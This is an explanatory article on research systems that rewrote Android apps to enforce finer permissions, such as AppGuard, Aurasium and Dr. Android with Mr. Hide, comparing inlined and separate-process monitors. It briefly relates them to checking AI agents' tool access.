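# Rewriting Android apps to enforce fine-grained permissions, and what it predicts for wrapping AI agent tools

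## Android permissions, app signing and the case for rewriting apps

App rewriting means changing how a finished app package behaves without access to its source code. Between 2011 and 2015, several research groups rewrote Android apps to check each sensitive operation, such as opening a network connection or reading the address book, against a policy narrower than the permissions Android itself offered. They did this without modifying the phone's own software. Developers who now put permission checks around AI agents' tools face a similar problem, and enough time has passed to see how the Android experiments turned out.

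### What a permission covered in 2012

A platform permission is a named right that an app must hold before Android lets it use a protected resource, such as the Internet, the GPS receiver or the user's contacts. The developer lists the permissions inside the app's package. In 2012, Android showed users that list only at installation, and they could accept all of it or go without the app. While the app stayed on the phone, users could not revoke its permissions or add restrictions of their own, a limitation that Backes, Gerling and colleagues (2013) criticized in *AppGuard*.

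The permissions were also broad. *Dr. Android and Mr. Hide* (Jeon, Micinski and colleagues, 2012) gives the example of Amazon's shopping app, which needed to reach amazon.com but could do so only with a permission that opened the whole Internet. Other permissions bundled unrelated things. READ_PHONE_STATE let an app find out whether a call was in progress, which a music player might reasonably want to know, but also let it read the IMEI, a number that identifies the handset and that advertisers used for tracking. The Internet permission also covered connections to sockets on the phone itself, so when a flaw in HTC's phones exposed detailed system logs through a local socket, every app with Internet access could read them.

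Text messages had the same problem. Xu, Saïdi and Anderson (2012) pointed out in *Aurasium* that once an app had permission to send messages, nothing stopped it from sending them to premium-rate numbers, which charge the user.

The installation screen did little to make up for this. Ha, Egelman and colleagues (2012), in *Android Permissions*, surveyed 308 Android users online and ran a laboratory study. In both, 17% of participants paid attention to the permissions during a given installation, and 42% of the laboratory participants did not know that permissions existed. However, a fifth of the laboratory group could describe a specific occasion when permissions had made them cancel an installation. A longer list of narrower permissions would hardly have helped people who were not reading the short one. Jeon and colleagues saw this risk and wanted fine-grained permissions, such as access to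 one Internet domain or one field of a contact, that were few and natural enough not to overwhelm users.

### How an app reaches the phone's resources

Android runs on the Linux kernel, the core program that controls the hardware. On a desktop computer, a program normally runs with the privileges of the person who started it. Android instead gives each app its own Linux user ID at installation, so the kernel stops apps from opening each other's private files, much as it does for people with separate accounts on a shared computer.

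An app can reach outside this compartment in two ways, as Backes, Bugiel and colleagues (2015) explain in *Boxify*. It can make a system call, a direct request to the kernel, to open a file or a network socket. Or it can send a message through Binder, Android's channel between processes. Apps use Binder to reach most of the phone's features, such as location and telephony, because the services that provide them run in their own processes. When a message arrives, Binder supplies the sender's user ID, and the receiving service checks whether that ID holds the required permission.

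Most permission checks happen in the system services. According to conference slides by Xu and colleagues, the kernel makes a few, including those for the Internet and the camera, by checking whether the app belongs to a special user group. For the Internet permission, group membership determines whether the app may open connections, but doesn't restrict where they go.

Android performs both kinds of check outside the app, in the service or kernel that receives the request. Most of an Android app is bytecode, instructions for a software runtime (in 2012, one called Dalvik). But an app may also include native code, machine code that the processor runs directly and the runtime does not control. Android's checks cover both equally, because the service or kernel receives only a request and a user ID, whichever code made the request. A check that rewriting adds inside the app is not guaranteed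 to cover both.

### What an app package contains

Android apps come as a single archive file, the APK. It contains a manifest, which declares the app's components and the permissions it requests; the bytecode, which was all in one file in apps of that time; resources such as images and screen layouts; any native libraries; and a signature.

The archive is easy to open. The open-source program apktool can take the bytecode apart into one readable file per class and put it back together, and AppGuard's developers found that Android kept the packages of installed third-party apps where any other app could read them. Bytecode is also easier to alter than machine code. Davis, Sanders and colleagues pointed out in *I-ARM-Droid* that Dalvik bytecode is structured and unambiguous, whereas the meaning of desktop processor instructions can depend on the context in which they run. A small research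 group could therefore repackage an app, which means unpacking it, changing or adding files, and building and signing a new installable package.

Signing was the awkward step in rewriting an app. Every Android package must carry a valid signature, tied to a certificate that serves as the developer's cryptographic identity. Who the developer actually is matters little, and many developers make their own certificates. The signature establishes common authorship. Two apps signed with the same certificate can share data if they declare it, and Android accepts an update only if its signature matches that of the installed app.

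Any change to the package breaks the original signature. Whoever made the change does not have the developer's private key, so they have to sign the app with a different one. Android then treats the rewritten app as the work of a different author, and will not install it as an update to the original or install the developer's next version as an update to it.

### Putting the monitor inside the program

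Anderson (1972), in *Computer Security Technology Planning Study*, a report for the US Air Force, described a reference monitor, a mechanism that checks every attempt by a program to use data, a device or another program against a list of what the program's user may do. The mechanism must be tamper-proof, it must always run, and it must be small enough to analyze and test completely.

Such a mechanism usually runs in the operating system, where memory-protection hardware protects it from the monitored program. *SASI Enforcement of Security Policies* (Erlingsson and Schneider, 1999) moved it into the monitored program. A separate monitor slows execution because the processor must switch to it and back at every check. It can also detect only a limited range of events. A monitor in the operating system detects system calls, but a policy may concern something that happens entirely within a web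 browser.

An inlined reference monitor is code inserted into a program to check its sensitive operations and allow, alter or block them. One of Erlingsson and Schneider's policies forbade a program to send messages after it had read a file. Their rewriter placed a small check before every instruction, then simplified the checks and removed the parts that could have no effect. *A Language-Based Approach to Security*, by Schneider, Morrisett and Harper, divides such a monitor into security events, security state and security updates. In the example above, the events are file reads and message sends, and the state is whether a read has happened yet. The updates are the code that records a read, or stops the program when it tries to send afterwards.

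Stopping the app is a crude response, because the user sees only a crash. AppGuard and several other tools of the time could instead block the forbidden call and return harmless made-up data, so that the app kept running.

Schneider and colleagues showed that a monitor that only watches a program run, wherever it sits, can enforce only rules whose violation shows up at a definite point in that run. It can enforce "never connect to this address", but not "let nothing about the contacts influence what leaves the phone", because whether information has flowed depends partly on what the program would have sent if the contacts had been different.

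Within that limit, two of Anderson's requirements matter most in judging an inlined monitor. Complete mediation means that every route to a protected resource passes through the check, so missing a single route breaks it. Vanoverberghe and Piessens called it non-trivial to achieve for bytecode from modern object-oriented languages in *A Caller-Side Inline Reference Monitor for an Object-Oriented Intermediate Language*.

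Protection from tampering is harder when the monitor and the program share the same memory. According to Erlingsson and Schneider, the rewriter must prevent the program from changing the monitor's variables, jumping around the checks, modifying its own code, or loading code that hasn't been rewritten. Their Java version relied on the language's type rules to keep the inserted variables and checks out of the program's reach, but native code on Android doesn't follow those rules.

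### Why researchers did not change Android instead

Surveying the field in the Boxify paper, Backes and colleagues found that the vast majority of proposals for finer checks extend the operating system, where Android's own checks already are. They conceded that such extensions give stronger security and are preferable in the long run. Davis and colleagues added that this approach requires no changes to apps and lets the monitor use system information that apps cannot see.

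Modified versions of Android were hard to get onto people's phones. Installing one generally meant rooting the phone (gaining the administrator-level control that manufacturers withhold), which could void the warranty and make the phone unstable. Each manufacturer also shipped its own variants of Android with its own drivers, so a research group would have had to port its changes to every model and repeat the work for each new version.

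The remaining option was to persuade the industry, but Xu and colleagues thought it equally difficult to bring Google, the phone makers and the mobile carriers together, because their incentives differed. Their prediction held up reasonably well. In 2015, Backes and colleagues found that Google and the vendors still rarely adopted researchers' extensions, though Android later added some control over individual permissions.

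An ordinary security app could not solve the problem either, because the isolation that stops apps from interfering with each other also stops a security app from watching or restricting other apps. Antivirus products on Android could therefore do little more than compare packages with lists of known malware. If a third party wanted to control what an app did while it ran on an unmodified phone, about the only thing they could change was the app's own package.

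The argument for rewriting was therefore that it could be deployed. Anderson had warned, writing about whole computer systems, that without security in the original design there is "little chance that it can be made secure by retrofit". Rewriting retrofits security to one app at a time. Its advocates accepted a monitor in a weaker position because the alternative was no monitor.

### Over-curious apps and hostile apps

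How much weaker depends on the app. Some apps collect more data than their users would like, but do so through ordinary Android calls and don't try to bypass checks. *Retrofitting Privacy Controls to Stock Android* (von Styp-Rekowsky, 2019) gives the example of social-network apps that silently copied people's entire address books to company servers. A monitor on the call that reads contacts is enough to handle such apps.

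A hostile app here means one with code meant to disable or bypass the monitor. The Boxify paper says that an inlined monitor might suit "benign-but-buggy" apps, but that an app that actively tries to escape will succeed because no strong boundary separates it from the monitor. Xu and colleagues had already acknowledged the lack of a boundary in 2012, while proposing ways to make escape harder.

Not all malware is written to evade a monitor. If a trojan sends premium-rate messages through Android's normal messaging call, a check on that call will catch it, as long as its author didn't expect one. Authors who do expect a check have good reason to write their malware differently. Malware collected before such monitors were in use is therefore poor evidence of how a monitor would perform against an app written to evade it, however many of the collected samples it stops.

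The main systems appeared within a few years of each other:

- **2012:** I-ARM-Droid, from the University of California, Davis, with the monitor inside the app.
- **2012–2013:** AppGuard, from Saarland University, also with the monitor inside the app.
- **August 2012:** Aurasium, from the University of Cambridge and SRI International, again inside the app but at a lower level of its software.
- **October 2012:** Dr. Android and Mr. Hide, from the University of Maryland and UCLA, with the monitor in a separate process.
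- **August 2015:** Boxify, from Saarland University, which leaves the app's code alone and runs it inside a restricted process.

Builders of AI agents, programs in which a language model decides which outside tools to call, face a similar choice. They too depend on tools that other people wrote, which often have more access than the task needs, so they must decide whether to put a check inside the tool, around it or in the platform underneath.

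## Monitors placed inside the app: Aurasium and AppGuard

When an app opens a network connection or sends a text message, the request passes through several layers of code before it leaves the app's process. The app calls a method (a named routine) in Android's Java libraries. That method calls others, and eventually one of them calls Android's native libraries. These call the C library, a set of basic functions that programs use to make system calls. All these layers run inside the app's process and share its memory, so a monitor placed there could intercept the request at any of them.

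Xu and colleagues traced both requests in a demonstration app, from the press of a button down to the C library. These are the main steps:

| Layer | Opening a connection | Sending a text message |
|---|---|---|
| The app's own code | onClick() | onClick() |
| Android's Java libraries | Socket.connect(), then OSNetworkSystem.connect() | SmsManager.sendTextMessage(), then BinderProxy.transact() |
| Android's native libraries | OSNetworkSystem_connect() | transact() |
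| C library | connect() | ioctl() |

Aurasium intercepts requests at the C library, just before they leave the process. AppGuard intercepts them earlier, at the Java methods that app developers call directly, such as sendTextMessage(). Most of the other differences between the two systems follow from where they intercept requests.

### How Aurasium gets into an app

Aurasium's scripts unpack an app with apktool and add a native library that intercepts calls, Java code that holds the policies and draws the prompts, and manifest entries that let Android recognize the added parts. The scripts then reassemble the package and sign it with a new key. In the source code that Xu and colleagues released, the additions come as one prebuilt bundle, which the scripts attach to whatever app the user supplies. The scripts don't have to find the sensitive calls in the app's own code, so it matters little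 how the developer organized that code or whether they obfuscated it.

The added code has to run before the app's own code, or the app could send requests unchecked. Android lets each app name one class, its application class, which the system starts before the app's screens and background services. Aurasium makes its own class the application class. If the developer has already defined one, Aurasium makes it inherit from Aurasium's class, so Aurasium's class still starts first.

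### Redirecting calls to the C library

Each native library on Android has a table with the addresses of the outside functions it uses, and Android fills in the table when it loads the library. To call the C library's ioctl(), for instance, the Binder library reads the address from its table and jumps there.

Aurasium overwrites selected addresses in the tables of the libraries in the app's process with the addresses of its own functions. Xu and colleagues describe this as redoing the linking between the libraries. When a library then calls connect(), it reaches Aurasium's version, which can examine the arguments and then pass the call to the real function, change it or refuse it.

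The intercepted functions cover most of what an app can do outside its own memory:

- connect(), which opens network connections, and getaddrinfo(), which looks up the numeric address behind a domain name;
- ioctl(), which carries Binder messages to Android's system services;
- read() and write(), which give access to files and some devices;
- fork() and execvp(), which start other programs;
- dlopen(), which loads native libraries.

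This catches a connection whether the app uses Android's web classes, opens a socket itself, or runs bytecode that it downloaded after installation, because all of these end in connect(). Xu and colleagues called the result "almost non-bypassable", arguing that Java code can neither make system calls directly nor write to arbitrary memory. They acknowledged that native code can do both.

### Decoding Binder messages

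The arguments to connect() show where the app is trying to connect, but the arguments to ioctl() show much less, because apps use that one function to reach nearly all of Android's services. In the C library, sending a text message, requesting a location and looking up a contact are all the same call with different blocks of data attached.

Aurasium therefore has to rebuild the original request from the raw data. A Binder message identifies the interface it is meant for (ISms for text messages) and gives the number of a method on that interface. The arguments follow in sequence, mostly without labels. To find the phone number in an outgoing text, Aurasium needs the method number for sending a text and the order in which Android writes the arguments. To give the app a false answer, it has to write a reply that the higher-level Java code can unpack without an error.

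None of this is part of the interface that Google promises to keep stable for developers. In their 2013 report on AppGuard, Backes and colleagues objected that any new Android release could break such decoding, and that it was hard to inject substitute values at this level.

### Prompts and the central policy app

Once Aurasium has rebuilt a request, its Java code applies a policy to it. The supplied policies cover private data, text messages, connections to malicious servers and attempts to gain administrator-level control of the phone. For many of these, Aurasium asks the user for approval. When an app tries to send a text, for example, Aurasium can hold the call and show the destination number and the message. If the user agrees, the call continues to the real ioctl(). If the user refuses, Aurasium blocks it, and can return a substitute value if the app requested information such as the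 handset's identifier.

A prompt like this gives users a far better basis for deciding than the installation screen, because it shows them one specific action at the moment the app attempts it. But it only helps if they read it, and an app that makes many requests will produce many prompts unless Aurasium saves the answers.

By default, each rewritten app carries its own policy. Xu and colleagues also wrote an optional app, the Aurasium Security Manager, that can make decisions for all the rewritten apps on a phone, so the user can manage them in one place. Even with the Security Manager, interception still happens inside each app.

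### Rewriting every call in advance

AppGuard went through two designs. The first, which Backes and colleagues described in a 2012 report, searched the app's bytecode for calls to sensitive methods and changed the code around each one. AppGuard itself ran as an ordinary app on the phone and did this in three steps:

1. It copied the policies, which were precompiled Java classes, into the app's bytecode file.
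2. It generated a class called MonitorInterface, with one guard method for each sensitive Android method. The guard method ran every policy check that applied.
3. It scanned the app for calls to the sensitive methods and inserted a call to the matching guard just before each one.

AppGuard also wrapped each pair of calls in an exception handler. Java code throws an exception to report a problem, which stops the current method and passes control to the nearest handler for that kind of exception. If a policy blocked a call and specified made-up data to return instead, AppGuard threw a special exception containing that data, and the inserted handler put the data where the app expected the real result.

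AppGuard needed to change very little of an app. With nine policies in place, it altered 36 of the 89,655 instructions in a German weather app and 235 of the 437,874 in WhatsApp. To find the right instructions, it had to analyze the app's class hierarchy, because a developer can write a class that inherits a sensitive method from an Android class. A call to the inherited method then appears in the bytecode under the developer's class name, so AppGuard had to add that name to its list.

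Java also has a feature called reflection, which lets a program choose a method by name while it runs, so the method's name need not appear in any call instruction. AppGuard therefore guarded the reflection methods too. When an app called one, the guard looked up which method the app was about to invoke and, if that method was sensitive, ran the corresponding check.

I-ARM-Droid, built by Davis and colleagues, also rewrites calls statically. Its user lists the methods to intercept and writes Java code to run in place of each. The rewriter puts that code into new "stub" methods and changes each call in the app to invoke a stub. If the original call acted on an object, such as a web address, the stub receives that object as an extra first argument, so the surrounding code can stay the same. For classes that developers extend, the rewriter adds "wedge" classes. If a developer's class extends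 Android's Activity class, which represents a screen, the rewriter inserts a wedge between the two, and any call the developer's class makes up to Activity passes through the wedge first. The prototype blocked reflection and refused to rewrite apps that contained native code.

Their approach grew into a more general tool, *RetroSkeleton* (Davis and Chen, 2013). An author writes a policy once and the system applies it to any app, with handlers that inspect reflective calls as they happen. One policy prompted the user about each network connection and paused the app's background thread until the user answered. Another replaced unencrypted web addresses with encrypted ones, using rules from the browser extension HTTPS-Everywhere. A third intercepted text bound for an app's buttons and labels and sent it to a web service for translation, although in testing the service only added markers to the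 text.

A static rewriter handles each call separately, so it can treat calls from different parts of an app differently. Davis and Chen suggested blocking network requests from an app's advertising library while allowing those from the rest of the app, but left this for later work.

However, a static rewriter can only change the calls it finds, so the first AppGuard missed bytecode that an app loaded from elsewhere after installation. Rewriting calls in advance also makes policy changes awkward. Von Styp-Rekowsky pointed out that the rewriter must either insert checks for every method a policy might later cover or process the app again whenever a policy covers a new method.

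### Redirecting the method itself

Putting one check at the start of openConnection() would be simpler than putting one before every call to it. The check would then run on every call, including calls from code the rewriter had never seen. But openConnection() belongs to Android's system libraries, which an ordinary app can't modify.

AppGuard's second version got around this by changing how Dalvik represented the libraries in memory, leaving the library files alone. Dalvik keeps a small record for each method, with a reference to the method's bytecode and details such as how many registers (temporary storage slots) it needs. These records are in the app process's memory, where native code can write to them.

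The second AppGuard therefore includes its own small native library. For each sensitive method, the library calls the standard function GetMethodID() to get a pointer to the method's record. It saves the record's reference to the bytecode, replaces it with a reference to AppGuard's code, and adjusts the register count to match. When the app calls the method, Dalvik runs AppGuard's code instead. Only AppGuard has the saved reference, which it uses to run the original method when a policy allows the call. The change doesn't affect other apps, because they have their own memory.

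Von Styp-Rekowsky compared AppGuard's technique to changing function pointers, which is roughly what Aurasium does. Both systems redirect calls by overwriting addresses, but Aurasium overwrites the ones native libraries use to call the C library, while AppGuard overwrites the ones Dalvik uses to find Java methods.

The rewriter now does much less. It adds an application class whose first instructions load the monitor and redirect the methods before the app's own code starts. If the app already has an application class, AppGuard makes its own class the parent of that one, much as Aurasium does. The policies are in a separate package that the app loads each time it starts, so AppGuard can change them without rewriting the app again.

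The rewritten app can read the user's settings from a file at a fixed location. Backes and colleagues chose a file over messages to AppGuard's main app because the rewritten app may make sensitive calls before the main app is ready to answer. The monitor sends log entries to the main app as Binder messages, storing them until the connection is ready.

The new design also covered reflection and bytecode loaded later, because both use the same method record. It covered native code that called Android's Java methods, but not native code that made system calls directly.

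An app might still try to find the monitor and recover the saved references. Java's type rules prevent ordinary code from reaching them, so an attacker working in Java would need reflection. AppGuard intercepts the reflection methods that look up classes and fields, and blocks access to its own classes and fields.

### The weather app, step by step

Backes and colleagues illustrated the system with the app of wetter.com, a German weather service. AppGuard's policy lets the app contact only wetter.com. Suppose the app tries to fetch an advertisement from another company's server:

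1. The app creates an object for the web address and calls openConnection() on it.
2. Dalvik looks up the method's bytecode and, because AppGuard has changed the reference, runs a short method that AppGuard generated, called a trampoline. It accepts the same arguments as the original.
3. The trampoline calls each guard that the policies have registered for openConnection(). One of them is checkConnection(), and the trampoline passes it the web address.
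4. The guard extracts the host name from the address and compares it with "wetter.com".
5. The names differ, so the guard throws an IOException, the exception that openConnection() normally throws when a connection fails.
6. The trampoline doesn't handle exceptions of this kind, so the exception passes up to the app. The original openConnection() never runs.

If the address had been on wetter.com, the guard would have returned without doing anything. The trampoline would then have tried any other guards, called the original method through the saved reference, and returned the connection to the app.

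Phones often lose their connection, and Java requires any code that calls openConnection() to handle an IOException or pass it on to code that will. An app can therefore handle a connection blocked with this exception as it would a network failure. AppGuard's guards may throw only exceptions that the surrounding code already handles, apart from the special one that carries substitute values.

The simple version of the guard compares the whole host name, so it would also refuse www.wetter.com. In their trial with the real app, Backes and colleagues used a pattern that accepted wetter.com and all its subdomains. The advertisements disappeared and the weather information kept working. Users didn't have to write such patterns, because AppGuard's settings screen let them choose from a list of hosts that an app had already tried to contact.

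A guard on openConnection() isn't enough to enforce the policy, since Java offers other ways to reach the network, so AppGuard's Internet policy also covers the constructors of several socket classes and various other network methods. An app can also send data out without making a connection itself, by asking the phone's browser to open a web address that contains the data. Backes and colleagues noted that a guard on startActivity(), the method for such requests, could stop this. They found these routes because they knew Android well, and a method-level policy can block only the routes its writers know about.

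The best response to a forbidden call varies with the app. For Twitter's app, which had been uploading people's address books, AppGuard returned a made-up result when the app looked up contacts. Users lost the friend-finding feature but could still add friends by hand. A flashlight app requested the camera to use its flash. AppGuard returned null, the Java value for "nothing", as if the phone had no camera, and the app lit up the screen instead. Backes and colleagues chose these examples themselves, and both apps happened to have a reasonable alternative when a call failed.

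### Policies that remember

The weather policy treats every call the same way regardless of what the app did before, but other rules depend on this history. AppGuard's developers express these rules as automata, which are diagrams of states with arrows that show which method calls an app may make in each state and which state comes next.

One example is an app from the German postal service, which sold stamps through premium-rate texts and phone calls. The user may want to allow this but limit the cost. For a limit of *n* charges, the automaton has states 0 to *n*, numbered by how many charges the app has made. In any state *k* below *n*, the app may send a premium message, which moves the automaton to state *k* + 1. State *n* has no transition for another message, so AppGuard suppresses the method call that would send it. If the limit is three, the fourth message isn't sent, but the app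 keeps running.

Theorists use the term "edit automaton" for a monitor that can drop or replace calls. For example, one of AppGuard's policies replaces an unencrypted connection with an encrypted one whenever an app is about to send secret data.

To enforce the cost limit, AppGuard guards sendTextMessage() and watches the messages apps use to ask Android to start a phone call. The policy stores the count in a field of its Java class, and it carries over from one call to the next. That field exists only while the app is running, so a monthly limit would also need permanent storage. Android apps also tend to run several threads at the same time. If two threads tried to send a message at once, both might pass the check before either had increased the count, unless the guard checked and increased the count in a single step. Backes and colleagues had not yet experimented with policies that depended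 on the order of events in different threads.

They wrote the automata in SOSPoX, a formal language that extended an earlier policy language. The guards that ran were Java classes, and the software to translate SOSPoX into Java automatically was still in progress. SOSPoX therefore let them state a policy precisely, but it didn't guarantee that the running code matched it.

### Handles in place of secrets

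AppGuard also tried to control where private data goes. A monitor can't do this just by watching a program's actions, so AppGuard kept the data away from the app. When an app calls a method whose result the policy marks as secret, the monitor stores the real result and gives the app a dummy value, called a handle, that contains no information about it. The app can pass the handle to methods that the policy allows to receive the secret. The monitor then substitutes the real data, runs the method and decides whether the result is secret too.

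Backes and colleagues worked through the example of a messaging app that checks which of the user's contacts already use the service. The app looks up the contacts and receives a handle to the list. It can step through the list, but when it requests a phone number, it gets another handle. It can convert that number into bytes, which are also secret, and then compute a hash of the bytes, a fixed-length code derived from the number. The policy doesn't mark the hash as secret, so the app receives the real value and may send it to its server, which compares it with the hashes of members' numbers.

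If the app passes a handle to any method that the policy doesn't mention, the method receives only the dummy. The monitor therefore doesn't have to track data through the app's own code, which would be slow and difficult. The same mechanism could ensure that a password typed into a particular box is sent only to one server, and only encrypted.

The protection depends on what the policy releases, though. As the app steps through the contacts, it learns whether there is another one, so it can count them. Hashed phone numbers can also be recovered, because there are few enough possible numbers for a server to hash them all and look up the match. Backes and colleagues warned that a policy that lets the app test secrets for equality would leak some information.

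### The dispute over level

In 2008, before Android's rewriting tools appeared, Vanoverberghe and Piessens set out the case for intercepting calls at a low level and at a high level. They chose the high level for their work on Microsoft's .NET. A low-level check makes it easy to limit a resource such as the network, because every higher-level method eventually has to use the same few functions. But developers and policy authors often can't tell which low-level functions a given method will use. They may also want to permit a high-level action while forbidding the low-level operation beneath it, such as letting a program write to a log but not otherwise touch the file system.

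AppGuard and RetroSkeleton both intercept calls to Java methods, and their papers criticize Aurasium for intercepting calls to the C library instead, mainly because this makes policies harder to read. At the Java level, a policy author who wants to restrict connections to wetter.com can compare against that name, using the same methods that app developers use. Davis and Chen, who built RetroSkeleton, argued that policy authors shouldn't need to know which C library calls an operation eventually produces. Java-level code can also return a complete Java object as a substitute value, while Aurasium must construct a reply in raw data.

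Backes and colleagues also argued that method-level interception can enforce policies that Aurasium can't, such as replacing MD5, an outdated hash function, with a newer one. Computing a hash involves no sensitive call to the C library, so Aurasium doesn't intercept it. They also had AppGuard require stronger passphrases in an encryption app by intercepting one of that app's own methods. Such policies are useful, but they have little to do with permissions. Anything that a platform permission protects lies outside the app's process, so a Java app has to go through the C library to reach it. The advantage of method-level interception for controlling access is therefore mostly convenience.

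A monitor at the lower level can catch calls that a method-level monitor misses. A method-level monitor needs a complete list of the methods that lead to each resource, and AppGuard's developers started from a map of methods to permissions that other researchers had compiled. Even if the list includes every official method, an app can bypass the monitor by including its own version of part of Android's Java libraries and calling the layers below directly. In the text message example, the app could build the Binder message itself and pass it to transact() without calling sendTextMessage(). AppGuard's guard would not run, but the message would still pass through ioctl(), where Aurasium could inspect it.

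Backes and colleagues admitted this weakness and said that it affects every inlined monitor that intercepts methods. In their report, they promise "complete mediation of security-relevant methods", which is narrower than complete mediation of the resources behind those methods. Adding transact() to the list would close this route, but the guard would then have to decode Binder messages, and AppGuard's developers had chosen the higher level to avoid that work.

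Aurasium and the second AppGuard both depended on Android's internals, Aurasium on the format of Binder messages and AppGuard on the layout of Dalvik's method records. AppGuard's developers, Backes and colleagues, thought their dependence was safer because the layout had not changed since the first version of Android and they expected to adapt easily if it did.

If an app collects more data than it should but uses Android's ordinary methods to do so, the gap beneath those methods hardly matters, and a policy that people can read and correct is more useful than covering a few extra routes. Aurasium is harder to evade for an app written to avoid monitoring, because Java code alone can't get below the C library, whereas AppGuard leaves room for evasion within Java.

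## A monitor in a separate process: Dr. Android and Mr. Hide

An app rewritten by Aurasium or AppGuard still holds every platform permission its developer requested. If it has the Internet permission, Android will let it connect anywhere, and only the monitor in the app's own memory restricts its connections. Dr. Android removes the permission by deleting the request from the app's manifest, and redirects the app's network calls to Mr. Hide, a separate program on the phone. Mr. Hide has the Internet permission, but it connects to a domain for the app only if the app has a narrower permission for that domain.

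Jeon and colleagues also wrote a library called hidelib, which goes into the rewritten app and passes its requests to Mr. Hide. Their analysis tool, RefineDroid, examines an app's code beforehand and suggests which narrow permissions the app needs.

### Four groups of permissions

Jeon and colleagues sorted the permissions in Android 2.3 by the kind of resource they give access to, expecting that one way of narrowing them would work for a whole group. Separate schemes for each permission would have been a lot of work, and users would have had to learn them all.

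| Group | Platform permissions | Examples | Method of narrowing | Narrow permissions built |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outside resources | 11 | Internet, text messages, memory card | List the allowed or forbidden destinations | InternetURL(d): connect only to domain d and its subdomains |
| Structured user information | 14 | Contacts, calendar, accounts | Release only some fields or records | ContactCol(c): read only field c of each contact |
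| Sensors | 7 | GPS, camera, microphone | Lower the quality of the signal | LocationBlock: location to within about 150 meters |
| System state and settings | 15 | Phone state, system settings | Separate the unrelated items | ReadPhoneState(UniqueID): get an identifier for the phone; WriteSettings(Ringtone): change the ringtone |

"Dr. Android and Mr. Hide" leaves the remaining permissions whole. Some already have only one purpose, such as letting an app start when the phone boots, and splitting the others would add little.

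LocationBlock cuts off the last digits of the coordinates, which leaves an area about the size of a city block. Jeon and colleagues explained in an earlier technical report, from December 2011, that adding random noise would have been weaker because an app could work out the true position from many readings. Android and iOS now let users share only an approximate location, as Berke and Johnson describe in *Approximate vs Precise* (2026).

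An app with ReadPhoneState(UniqueID) gets a fixed substitute value when it requests the phone's identifier, so it can still count its users but never receives the real IMEI. InternetURL(d) requires more trust, because an app allowed to contact amazon.com can send Amazon any data it has.

Five narrow permissions are a small sample of the 47 platform permissions in the table. Jeon and colleagues built at least one narrow permission for each group, but didn't test whether the same methods would work for others, such as those for the camera or text messages.

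### Where Mr. Hide sits

Mr. Hide is a group of background services, each of which runs in its own process and uses a single platform permission. When an app sends one of them a request through Binder, the service checks with Android whether the sender holds the right narrow permission, then carries out the request or throws a security exception. Android's own location and telephony services work in much the same way, so an app can use Mr. Hide like a system service, although a research group wrote it and the user installed it.

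Android made this fairly easy by letting any app define new permissions, which other apps could then request in their manifests. Users saw these on the installation screen along with the ordinary ones. But an Android permission is just a name and can't take a parameter such as a domain, so Jeon and colleagues put the domain in the name. The permission for google.com is one of a family whose names begin with "hidelib.permission.net". Each permission must be defined before the user installs an app that requests it, so Mr. Hide comes with a list of common domains and a screen for adding others.

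Inside the app, hidelib offers the same classes and methods as the parts of Android it replaces, so the developer's code can call it without further changes. The system's security doesn't depend on hidelib, because requests from an app that altered or bypassed the library would still have to pass Mr. Hide's check, which runs in a separate process whose memory the app can't access.

### The Amazon app, step by step

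Amazon's shopping app goes through the system like this:

1. The user runs RefineDroid on the app's package. RefineDroid reports that narrower permissions could replace the app's Internet, location and phone state permissions, and it finds nine domains in the code.
2. The user gives Dr. Android the package and the list of permissions to narrow. Dr. Android unpacks the package, deletes the platform permissions from the manifest and adds Mr. Hide's permissions in their place.
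3. Dr. Android merges hidelib into the app's bytecode. It then changes the app's references to Android's networking, location and telephony classes so that they point to hidelib's versions. The Amazon app has 114,691 instructions and needed 174 changes.
4. Dr. Android adds code that connects the app to Mr. Hide at startup, rebuilds the package and signs it with a new key.
5. When the user opens the app and it tries to reach amazon.com, hidelib forwards the request to Mr. Hide's Internet service. The service checks the app's permission for that domain and opens the connection in its own process. It gives the app a stand-in number for the connection, which the app uses in later requests to send and receive data.
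6. If the app tries a domain for which it has no permission, the service refuses.
7. When the app requests the phone's location or identifier, it gets the shortened coordinates or the made-up number.

Step 3 is harder for some classes. Apps get Android's location manager from a method that can return many kinds of manager, so the call alone doesn't show which kind the app is requesting. Dr. Android looks for the point where the app converts the result to a location manager, and substitutes hidelib's version there.

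Contacts need different treatment, because apps look them up in a database at a fixed address inside the phone. Mr. Hide runs a second database interface at another address and returns only the fields the app may read. Dr. Android changes the address wherever the app uses it, including where the developer typed it as plain text.

### When the rewriter misses a call

If Dr. Android misses a network call because the app makes it through reflection or from native code, Android blocks the call because the app has no Internet permission. If AppGuard's list of methods lacks the one that an app uses, the connection succeeds and nobody notices. Both systems are bound to miss some calls, but a call that Dr. Android misses breaks a feature, which a user can see and report.

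In their 2011 report, Jeon and colleagues claimed complete mediation on these grounds, and said Android's own check would block bypasses through dynamic loading, reflection and native code. Backes and colleagues, who built AppGuard, accepted the point and called the design "fail-safe by default". The strongest argument for a separate process is that the app cannot regain permissions its manifest no longer requests, even if the rewriter is imperfect and the app is hostile.

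But the guarantee covers only what a platform permission protects. At the time, any Android app could read the user's photos without a permission, so Dr. Android had no permission to remove. AppGuard could block that access because it intercepts methods whether or not Android requires a permission for them. Removing the Internet permission also doesn't stop an app from sending data out through the phone's browser. AppGuard's developers had proposed guarding that route.

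Removing a permission can also crash an app, since many developers never wrote code to handle a refusal. *URANOS* (Schreckling, Huber and colleagues, 2013) removes an unwanted permission from the manifest and, to prevent crashes, wraps each call that needed it in a handler that catches Android's security exception and returns a default value. It has no separate service to carry out requests, so it can remove a permission but can't replace it with a narrower one.

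URANOS also lets a user deny a permission to an advertising library while the rest of the app keeps it. The permission then has to stay in the manifest, so only the wrappers inside the app restrain the library. Whenever one part of an app needs the full permission, a call that gets past the wrappers no longer fails safely.

Some code checks for a permission before trying to use it. Jeon and colleagues found that AdMob, Google's advertising library, checked for the Internet permission and showed no ads if the app lacked it, even when Mr. Hide could fetch them. In the 2011 version, Dr. Android replaced the result of that check with the value for "granted".

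### AppGuard's objections

Backes and colleagues accepted that the design fails safely, but they preferred to keep the monitor inside the app. One reason they gave was that Mr. Hide must hold the permissions of all the apps it monitors. They argued that this breaks the principle of least privilege, the rule that a program should have only the access its task requires.

Splitting the monitor into single-permission services partly addresses this, because an error in the code that sets ringtones doesn't give apps Internet access. But Android had no narrower permission for the Internet service, so it can reach every domain, and a mistake in its domain check could give every rewritten app access to the whole Internet.

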